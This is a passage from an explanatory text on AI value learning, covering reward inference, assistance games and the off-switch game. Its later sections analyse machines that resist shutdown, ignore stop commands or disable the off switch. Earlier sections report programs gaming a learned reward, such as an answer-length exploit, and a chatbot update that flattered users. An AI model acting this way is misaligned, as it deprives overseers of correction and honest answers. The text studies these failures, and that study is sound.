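where the sum covers every option c′ in C. A reward function can score what a robot does, but it can't score a sentence or a push. The function ψ therefore translates each option into the robot behaviour it stands for. If an option could stand for several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward.

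In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories on the screen, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model when β = 1. In a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have performed. When someone pushes a robot's arm to correct it, the options are all the pushes they could have given, and ψ smoothly adjusts the rest of the robot's path to fit each push. For an instruction, the options are all the things the person might have said.

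When the evidence is the state of the world, the options are all the states in which the person could have left it. Jeon and colleagues' version differs slightly from RLSP, the algorithm that inferred Alice's preferences from her room. RLSP accounts for the fact that there are three ways to pick two apples in three days but only one way to pick three, while Jeon and colleagues' version averages over the possible histories of each state. In the apple example, this changes the best estimate of θ from 0.69 under RLSP to 0.42.

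Instructions show why it matters what else a person could have chosen. Suppose Alice tells her robot to keep off the flowers. A robot that stands still all day obeys her, but that probably isn't what she wants. The robot considers two hypotheses. Under the first, she wants it to walk round to the gate, so walking there is worth 4 and standing still is worth 0. Under the second, she wants it to stand still, and the values are swapped. Her instruction allows both behaviours, so their average reward is 2 under either hypothesis.

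Suppose the only other thing she could have said was "stand still". At β = 1, she would say "keep off the flowers" with probability 0.88 if she wanted the robot to go to the gate, and with probability 0.12 if she wanted it to stand still. A robot that started with even odds should now be 88% sure that she wants it to go to the gate, because she would probably have said "stand still" if she had wanted that.

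But if the robot thinks she could also have said "go round to the gate", her actual words fit both hypotheses equally well, and the probability falls back to 50%. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot can easily be wrong about the options when nobody has listed them. Comparisons largely avoid this problem because the options are on the screen.

### How much an answer can tell

A choice from a larger set of options can carry more information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A comparison of two trajectories carries at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and a choice among 1,024 trajectories carries at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

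The real amounts are usually lower. If the machine is already 90% sure which clip a rater will pick, the answer carries only 0.47 bits. Demonstrations also contain a lot of irrelevant detail. If the 1,024 trajectories differ only in whether they cross a flowerbed and in things Alice doesn't care about, at most one of the ten bits is about her preferences.

Jeon and colleagues compared the two sources in simulated grids of 25 by 25 squares, with a program that always answered correctly. Demonstrations gave more information at first but soon added little. Comparisons were slower but eventually identified the reward more precisely, probably because a perfect demonstration shows only the best route, while a comparison can also show which of two bad routes is worse. Using demonstrations first and comparisons later worked best.

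Information isn't the only consideration. The table compares six sources, based on the evidence in this and earlier sections.

| Source | Cost to the person | Information | Situations nobody has met | Typical errors | How someone could game it | Does the person know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday behaviour | None | Plentiful but ambiguous | Not covered | Mistaking habit or temptation for preference | A website can encourage the behaviour it measures | Often not |
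| Demonstrations | High, and may need skill | High | Only those the person can act out | Mistaking clumsiness for preference | The demonstrator can behave better than usual | Yes |
| Comparisons | A few seconds each | At most 1 bit each | Covered, if someone can show or describe them | Haste, misunderstanding, wording | The machine can make bad outputs look good | Yes |
| Corrections | Low, but the person must be there | Moderate | Only what the robot actually does | Reacting too late or too strongly | The robot can misbehave when nobody is watching | Yes, though not always that it is a lesson |
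| Instructions | Low | Varies widely | Covered | Ambiguity and things left unsaid | The machine can exploit loopholes | Yes |
| State of the world | None | Varies, and can reflect years of effort | Not covered | Mistaking accident for intention | Another person can rearrange things | Usually not |

The fourth column is probably the strongest argument for asking. Suppose a household robot could find out what its owner wants for her birthday by reading her diary. It has no record of how she reacts to robots reading her diary, but it can ask her whether she would mind. Her answer may be less reliable than a record of what she has done, since people are often wrong about how they would feel in a new situation.

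The last column favours watching, at least if the only aim is accuracy. People who know that a machine is learning from them may act differently, like the Tempo user who blocked WhatsApp for the week. But if they don't know, they can't object or explain themselves.

### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested both watching and asking on nine games, without showing the learning program the score. One version only imitated an expert player. Another learned only from comparisons between clips of play, and a third started with imitation and then used comparisons to learn a reward. A fourth also automatically counted clips of the expert as better than clips of its own early play. The versions that used comparisons received up to 6,800 of them, mostly from a separate program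 that always picked the clip with the higher score, though some tests used human raters.

Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Pong and the racing game Enduro, it also beat the human expert, which a perfect copy of the expert could not have done. But comparisons alone achieved nothing in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. A beginner's play in those games gives raters nothing useful to compare. Demonstrations showed the program where to go, and typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

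Demonstrations didn't always help. The expert was fairly poor at Enduro, and starting from those demonstrations made the program worse. In Breakout, where players knock bricks out of a wall with a ball, the expert never used the best tactic, which is to tunnel through the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it. Automatically preferring the expert's clips therefore lowered the program's score.

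Human raters did better than the scoring program only in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. They tended to prefer clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. They meant to help, but this created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the game-playing program kept repeating some pointless behaviour that the raters had encouraged. In Montezuma's Revenge the raters also disliked seeing the character die, although the game doesn't deduct points for it. This dislike could count as a mistake or as a preference the score leaves out.

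These results don't settle whether watching is worse than asking. The watch-only version copied the expert's actions without inferring a reward, and copying is known to do badly in these games. But inferring a reward wasn't yet a good alternative. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) describes tests in which the leading IRL methods failed at Atari games even with nearly perfect demonstrations.

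### A reward from demonstrations alone

Researchers are now trying demonstrations again, this time with language models. PARED, a method from Wiliński and colleagues, learns a reward from examples of good answers, without anyone comparing answers. It describes each answer by eight numbers, which include its length, its mix of topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier then learns to tell the demonstrations from the model's own answers. An answer's reward is log D, where D is the probability the classifier gives it of being a demonstration.

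The researchers train the model to produce answers with a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. As the model improves, they retrain the classifier on its latest answers.

PARED was tested on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children. For 800 new requests, another model then compared the answers produced using PARED with the original Qwen model's answers.

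| Training | Wins against the original model, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 79.0% |
| PARED without copying first | 72.1% |
| Copying, then maximising helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% |
| Copying, then DPO | 82.0% |
| Copying, then PARED | 85.8% |

PARED therefore extracted information from the demonstrations that copying had missed. It helped more when demonstrations were scarce. With 500, copying won 57.9% of the time, and adding PARED raised this to 65.5%. But PARED didn't always do best. With Google's Gemma 3-4B, copying followed by PARED won 61.8% of the time, while copying followed by simply maximising the two scores won 75.9%.

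The lead over DPO doesn't show that learning from demonstrations works better than learning from human preferences. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, and the DPO version didn't use human comparisons either. The researchers made its preference pairs by treating each demonstration as better than one of the model's own answers, so the experiment compares two ways of using demonstrations.

This also hardly counts as watching people. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, and a Gemma model supplied the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. A Gemini model judged the final answers, and Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that its judgements may simply reflect a bias towards a certain style. People's values entered mainly through what these models had already learned about those values.

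The reward depended on only eight features, however, so the researchers could see what it was measuring. When they stopped retraining the classifier, they found that it was rewarding length. The average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The win rate was only 58.1%, far below what copying alone achieved. With retraining, the average answer stayed near 648 tokens.

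Ibarz and colleagues had found the same problem with rewards learned by asking. In three games, a program trained on a fixed reward model learned to exploit the model's mistakes, and the predicted reward rose while the real score fell sharply. A machine that optimises hard against an old estimate of what people want will find the estimate's errors, whether the evidence came from watching people or asking them.

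### Eating the whole bowl

What people do can also conflict with what they say. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away.

Their model applies this to a website that shows one item after another. It divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats what the reflective self wants as what the user really wants. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self, and the time it takes could have been spent on something worth W. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. With probability p, the item is so moreish that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one, whatever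 the reflective self wants. If the user visits at all, the expected benefit S and the expected number of items T are

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit the user wanted, and the second covers the part after that, when the user can't stop. The reflective self knows this may happen and stays away if S would be negative.

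The table shows what happens when v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 9 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.909 | 0.9 | 20 | 0 |
| Even more moreish | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0, because the user stays away | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |

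A company that sees visits lengthen from 10 items to 20 can't tell whether it has doubled the benefit to its users or eliminated it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only how strongly its content makes people want more, the content that keeps people longest always gives them exactly zero benefit. Visits lengthen up to that point, but increasing the pull any further makes people quit altogether.

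Gorman and Armstrong's simulated video site harmed its users because it was trying to get videos watched. The company in this model wants its users to be happy, and harms them only because it infers what they want from what they do. Users can still benefit as items become more moreish, up to a point, if the items also become more valuable.

If the model is right, a company should pay more attention to whether people choose to come back than to how long they stay, because the reflective self decides whether to return. But this depends on treating the reflective self as the real one. Someone who resolves every year to read more novels may still prefer watching football videos.

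### What Twitter users said they wanted

Russell's claims about social media needed better evidence than he had, and his centre later funded some. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; final version in *PNAS Nexus*, 2025) compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted to see.

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. That ranking used predictions of which tweets a user would reply to, share or linger over. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

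The table gives the effects of Twitter's ranking in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the ratings of the newest tweets varied.

| Rating | Twitter's ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| How the reader felt about their own political out-group | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
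| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the site, so by that measure users preferred it. When asked, users preferred the tweets it chose only very slightly overall, and they liked the political tweets it chose less than the newest ones. Their behaviour and their answers therefore conflicted mainly over political tweets.

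The study doesn't show that the ranking had a lasting effect on anyone, because participants gave their reactions immediately after reading each tweet. Milli and colleagues mention experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between political groups.

The researchers also simulated a timeline made of the ten tweets each person said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People's considered answers were therefore biased too, towards tweets that agreed with them.

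The researchers also tried putting less hostile tweets first when a person liked several equally, which greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side. All these simulations had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had picked about half of those. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and some may have got tired of rating tweets.

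Designers can also choose a standard of their own. Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month experiment covering roughly 20 million posts. One feed ranked posts from very frequent posters lower, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Users saw less toxic content and still enjoyed the platform. The researchers decided what counted as toxic or constructive in that feed.

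### Answers that mislead

People's answers also depend on the wording of the question. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When one response was described as certain to save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When the same response was described as meaning that 400 people would certainly die, only 22% chose it. A reward model trained on answers to the first wording would score the certain option 0.94 higher than the gamble, while one trained on answers to the second would score it 1.27 lower. Collecting more answers from either group alone would not reveal the problem.

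People also give answers that make them look good. After elections, surveys regularly find more people who say they voted than official records show. A rater may say that a chatbot should not help a user write a cruel joke, then laugh at one later that day. It is hard to distinguish an answer given to look good from sincere disapproval of one's own behaviour, which is what asking is meant to reveal.

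Raters can also reward flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too agreeable. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. A user who is told that their business plan is brilliant is likely to press thumbs-up, even if they wanted an honest opinion when they asked. Asking for a rating, much like counting clicks, then records how they felt about the answer rather than what they had wanted from it.

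### Asking for reasons

A machine that observes only a choice has to infer the reason for it. Someone who puts solar panels on their roof may care about the climate or the electricity bill. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's explanations help with this, using a 2020 survey about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, such as having the municipality take the lead or leaving things to the market, and 876 participants explained at least one of their choices.

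The aim was to rank five values for each person: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. The method that used only choices had a table of which values each policy served, and it scored each value by adding up the points the person gave to those policies. But the table linked cost-effectiveness to all six policies, so this method ranked it first for everybody, however they had divided their points.

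The combined method used people's reasons to correct the table for each person. For example, if someone supported building large power plants in only a few places and said this would protect the landscape, but didn't mention money, the method could stop counting their points for that option towards cost-effectiveness.

To check the rankings, two evaluators read what participants had chosen and written, and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. The method that combined choices with written reasons matched their judgments 2.64 times as often as the method that used only choices. Using only the reasons worked almost as well as combining the two.

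This is encouraging, but the comparison favours the methods that used reasons. The method that used only choices could hardly have done well with that table, and the evaluators had read the same explanations that the better methods used. Those methods also assumed that people's explanations reveal their values, but someone who dislikes the council might complain about the cost because it seems more respectable. Even after reading the explanations, the evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons that both had made, and the figure of 2.64 comes from those 122. Liscio and colleagues think the best check would be to ask the participants themselves.

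## What changes when the person and the machine interact?

Most of the methods so far separate learning from acting. People drive taxis, arrange their rooms or compare answers, and a machine turns the record into a reward function that it uses later. In an assistance game, the machine helps while it is still learning what the person wants, and the person can adapt to what it seems to have learned. Hadfield-Menell described a game of this kind in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The human and AI players share a goal because the AI is meant to act for the person, but only the person knows the goal.

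### One reward, known to one player

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out that one fault in running IRL on a person and giving the learned reward function to a robot is that the robot would pursue the person's goals as if they were its own. A robot that watches its owner in the morning will learn that she wants coffee, but it should then make her some, not try to get coffee for itself. Designers can fix this by giving the robot the permanent aim of maximising her reward.

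The other fault, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes she acts as efficiently as she would alone. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A teacher explains the steps, points out where the spare coffee is, and lets the learner try, even if the first cup is bad.

Their game has these parts:

- a set of states of the world, S
- a set of actions for the person, A_H, and another for the robot, A_R
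- the probability T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) that a pair of actions in state s leads to state s′
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on which of them is the true one
- a probability P₀(s₀, θ) for each combination of first state and reward parameter
- a discount factor γ.

The game begins with a first state and reward parameters θ drawn at random. Both players know the odds, but only the person sees θ. At each step they both act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies maximises the expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, a_H, a_R; θ)]. Because the players share the reward, the person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so nobody has to add either as a separate goal.

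Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always a best pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's current beliefs about θ. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a well-studied problem in which a single decision-maker can't see part of the situation. POMDPs are still very hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational.

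The model also assumes that the person knows θ from the start, which is often untrue. Someone who has just moved to a new town doesn't yet know which café they like best. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still discovering which option suited them. A robot that allowed for this could usually help, but one that treated their early experiments as settled preferences could leave them worse off than if they had no help.

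### Why it can pay to teach

In the 2016 paper's example, Alice values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot starts by treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Alice first makes two items, in any mixture. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Say θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly better. If she acts as she would alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 in total. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she likes the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The combined value rises from 46.92 to 51.

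In general, starting with two staples gives a total of 92(1 − θ), while starting with one of each gives 51. One of each is therefore better than two staples when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446). By the same reasoning, it is better than two of the other item when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554). Someone working alone would have no reason to make one of each unless θ were exactly 0.5. So even when a robot expects people to act as if they were alone, they may get more of what they want from it by acting differently.

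The paper tested this on a simulated grid, with a program playing the person. The program steered the robot for the first half of each game. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and moved by itself. The reward depended on how near the robot was to certain points. The robot knew where the points were, but not how good or bad each one was.

In one version the program collected as much reward as it could. In the other it gave up some reward to take a more instructive route, whose features resembled what the robot would expect, on average, from someone with the true reward. In one example with two good areas, the first version went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other, while the teaching version visited both.

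Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot did better after being taught, with either three points or ten, and it estimated the reward more accurately. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL in both versions, so only the teacher had changed. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed a moderate level of rationality. It learned nothing from the route if it assumed too little, and if it assumed too much, many different rewards predicted the same route, so the teacher could not show which was right.

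The program had exact information about how the robot learned, which most people lack. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also accept that nobody can program the human player to follow an agreed plan. Still, their result suggests that designers should expect people to start teaching a robot once they are used to it.

### Reading an action as a lesson

In the office example, the robot makes the same things whether or not it realises that Alice is teaching. In other cases, the outcome depends on whether the robot realises that the person is teaching. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes out of four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places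 the third block and the robot places the last.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that she wants the wide shape. If she does, she has to put her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, either place is fine, so a robot that thinks she is ignoring it expects her to choose the side half the time. When she puts her block at the side, this robot calculates the probability of the wide shape as

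0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33.

The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts the last block on top. The person would also have spoiled the wide shape by putting her own block on top, so nothing she can do will get her the wide shape. This is true whenever the robot's starting probability for the wide shape is below one third. Having the robot assume that she is more rational doesn't help, because placing a block at the side is perfectly rational for either shape.

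A robot that expects the person to teach it can infer more from where she puts her block. If she had wanted the tall shape, she would have put the block on top, which would have left no doubt. She put it at the side, so she must want the wide shape. The probability that she wants the wide shape rises from 0.2 to almost 1, and the robot finishes the shape she wanted.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in a class of games they call action-separable, one round of this reasoning produces the best possible pair of strategies, and the machine learns what the person wants in a single step. In these games, every goal has an action that signals only that goal, and the person loses nothing by taking it. The proof also assumes the limit in which both players become perfectly rational. The researchers computed the block example and didn't test it with people. Someone who wanted the tall shape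 but happened to start at the side would now get the wide one.

Other researchers have worried that a robot that looks for lessons may find them where nobody intended any. The two authors reply that such a robot at least responds more to what people do. With such a robot, the person who got the wrong shape could put her block on top next time, while a robot that expects no teaching gives her no way to get the wide shape.

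### The off switch

A person who can't make a robot understand her may still want to switch it off. Russell expected a capable machine with a fixed objective, such as fetching coffee, to resist, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when a machine that is unsure of its objective would let a person switch it off.

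A robot considering an action can take it at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or defer. Deferring means telling the person what it plans to do and letting her either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
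|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who always judges rightly | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a person who errs with probability ε | 10(1 − ε) | −12ε | 6 − 10.8ε |

If the person always judges rightly, deferring to her is worth 4.8 more than acting, because that is the average harm she prevents (0.4 × 12). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The robot needs no special instruction to respect the off switch, because her decision to use it is useful information.

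This works only because her decision depends on whether the action is good. If lightning had a 50% chance of stopping the robot whether or not the action was good, waiting would be worth 0.6, and the robot would do better to act.

People are somewhere between the perfect judge and the lightning. In this example, deferring is best while ε is below 0.44, so the machine should defer even to a person who is wrong quite often. The paper instead models a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. Deferring can also be foolish, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

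How much human error the robot tolerates depends on how sure it is that the action is good. If its probability that the action is good rises from 0.6 to 0.99, acting is worth 9.78 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.02ε, so it will defer only to someone who is wrong less than 1.2% of the time. A robot that is certain the action is good will not defer to anyone who might wrongly stop it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the person first sends the robot information about her preferences. When her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

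Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that assumes any action might be good or bad has no basis for choosing which one to propose, and this problem gets worse as the number of possible actions grows. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified.

### When the machine is wrong about what it wants

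The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct, even if incomplete. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when they are wrong. In his example, the robot can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows the value of θ.

In one machine out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign where the minus should be. This machine calculates that the risky option is worth 2 or 54. It takes that option whatever the person advises, because even the lower value is more than 1. If she then tells it to shut down, which is worth 0, it carries on. Learning more about θ doesn't help, because the mistake is in how the machine interprets θ. A wrong sign and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which loses her 50 each time, or 2.5 on average. That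 is more than she can gain from all the other cases together, so she would be better off without the machine.

Carey says a wrong prior would cause the same trouble but doesn't work through a case. In the off-switch example, suppose the action really has a 0.6 chance of being good, but the machine's prior is 0.99 and the person errs 5% of the time. The machine calculates that acting is worth 9.78 and deferring 9.40, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 1.2 and deferring would have been worth 5.46.

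His alternative is to hard-code obedience to the shutdown instruction, so that the machine doesn't decide whether to follow it. The person can then order the safe option and switch off any machine that takes the risky one, which gives her 0.9 on average. But a faulty machine that can avoid the place where the button works will do so. Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down makes even machines that aren't faulty shut down. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by carrying on works if avoiding the button slightly reduces its reward, but fails if avoiding the button slightly increases it.

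The off-switch paper did list wrong models as a matter for future work, and its theorem is true under its assumptions. The two ideas can also work together, since Carey's hard-coded machine still learns the reward from the person in every other respect. But he seems right that people mainly need an off switch for when something else has already gone wrong, and the theorem leaves those cases out. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions that together guarantee that a machine in an assistance game shuts down when it should. They include that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, and that the machine knows everything the person has observed. In practice, someone may reach for the switch because she has seen something the machine hasn't.

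### When the machine has nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised an objection he calls the problem of fully updated deference, which applies even if the programmers make no mistakes. The robot defers because it can learn from the person's decision. Once it has learned everything it can from her, it no longer has that reason to defer.

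This can happen even when the robot is uncertain. Suppose it has read all of Alice's messages and can predict perfectly whether she will press the switch. It may still be only 60% sure that its plan is good for her, but watching her decide won't change that figure. If waiting has any disadvantage, the robot should go ahead.

The robot may not even let Alice decide in the meantime. If she is wrong 10% of the time, deferring to her is worth 4.92. If the robot could disable the switch, study her for a month, and then judge with a 1% error rate, that would be worth 5.89, minus any loss from the delay. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the switch is the robot's only source of information, but they note that with other sources the robot might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it can, and decide afterwards.

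One reply is that if the robot's beliefs are correct, nobody has much to fear from it at that point. It would know that people don't want to be harmed and that they often want to have the last word. Suppose the robot is 99.9% sure that its plan is good, and Alice errs 10% of the time. Overruling her then gains about 1 unit on average. If the robot has learned that she dislikes being overruled enough to outweigh that gain, it would still defer to her.

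But the machine has to have learned that correctly. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so a machine with a mistaken idea of how people choose can become increasingly certain of the wrong reward function. Yudkowsky's objection then becomes Carey's, except that the machine no longer responds to correction.

Another solution comes from Russell's own view that a machine can never know exactly what people want and that their preferences keep changing. A robot that expects Alice to change her mind has a reason to keep her around to ask, but only as long as it expects to learn more from her than it could find out or predict without her.

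### Asking when it matters

The off switch is one case of a more general benefit. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and nine others, argues for that benefit and compares assistance games with the two-stage approach of learning a reward first and optimising it later.

In the main example, a robot has to bake a pie for somebody who is busy elsewhere. It doesn't know which filling she wants, but every pie needs dough, so it makes the dough, waits until she is free, and then asks about the filling. A robot that had to finish learning before it acted couldn't start the dough until she was free, and one that had to stop learning when it started acting would have to guess the filling.

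An assistant can also wait to ask a question until the answer matters. In another of their examples, the apples may turn out to have worms, and the robot doesn't know whether she would want them in the bin or on the compost. Suppose that each question causes her 1 unit of annoyance and that one batch of apples in five has worms. Asking in advance causes 1 unit per batch, while asking only when worms appear causes 0.2 on average. If fifty things might go wrong in a kitchen, a robot that asked about all of them in advance would be unbearable.

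Real systems don't always keep the stages separate. In the Atari experiments with human feedback, the raters kept judging new clips while the program was learning to play. But the program that chose the moves didn't account for the answers still to come, so it had no reason to wait for them before deciding. An assistant in Shah's sense, by contrast, plans around the answers it expects to get.

Planning like this takes far more computation and requires a model of how the person will respond. Most early assistance games therefore had at most about ten possible goals and were set in small grids where the person wanted something like lemons or gemstones.

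### Building houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger problem in *AssistanceZero*. In their version of the computer game Minecraft, a person builds a house whose outline only they can see, and an assistant tries to help. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten types of block, counting air, so there are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Placing or removing a block earns both players +1 if it brings the building closer to the goal and −1 if it moves it further away.

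PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, could build a house it had been shown but hardly helped when it had to guess what the house should look like. Early in training, nearly every block it placed was wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even the best version, with extra encouragement to place blocks, built only 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero is based on AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible sequences of moves, which requires the rules and the score. In an assistance game, the machine is given neither the goal nor the person's next action. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to estimate probabilities for both, which the search uses. Working with the same simulated builder, this assistant built 27% of the house.

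The assistant trained with a simulated person, whose realism limited how good the assistant could be. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared several ways to imitate them. Simulated people who were close to rational built far too fast, finishing at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Assistants trained with these near-rational simulations were the worst. Pure imitations of the recordings were too slow, finishing 17%. The best model combined imitation with some planning and finished 44%.

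The researchers then compared their assistant with two others, trained in ways that resemble the first stages of chatbot training. One learned to predict what a builder would do next. The other was the same model, trained further on recordings of an expert human helper. Each worked with the best simulated builder on houses that weren't in its training data.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the builder placed or removed | Share built by the assistant |
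|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player, in varying orders. They didn't know which helper was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the row.

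This is good evidence that an assistance game can work with a huge number of goals and with real people. The comparison is weaker evidence about chatbots. The imitating assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from, and there was no full RLHF version because the researchers couldn't see how anyone would judge a single action, such as one step to the left. The setting also suited the method, because the algorithm could check every block against the true house during training, which isn't possible for goals like a good marriage or career.

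### Guarantees, and language models

AssistanceZero works well in practice, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best strategy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient algorithms with such a guarantee, for a simpler game played over many rounds. In each round the person sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1.

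Their benchmark is the best pair of fixed rules the two players could have followed, chosen with hindsight. The algorithms guarantee that the players' average reward will eventually be at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what that pair would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless RP and NP, two classes of problem that computer scientists believe to be different, are the same.

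In the basic version, the total shortfall from that 63% grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so halving the average shortfall per round takes about sixteen times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant agree beforehand on a code in which sequences of the person's actions stand for instructions, the total grows roughly as √T, and halving the average takes only four times as many rounds.

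The guarantee requires a finite list of actions. Preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the players do, and the assistant must see the reward after every round. The person must also follow an algorithm, as the assistant does, so that her strategy stays stable enough for the assistant to catch up. This last condition is the hardest to meet outside a proof, because few people would follow an algorithm to get help with a task like shopping.

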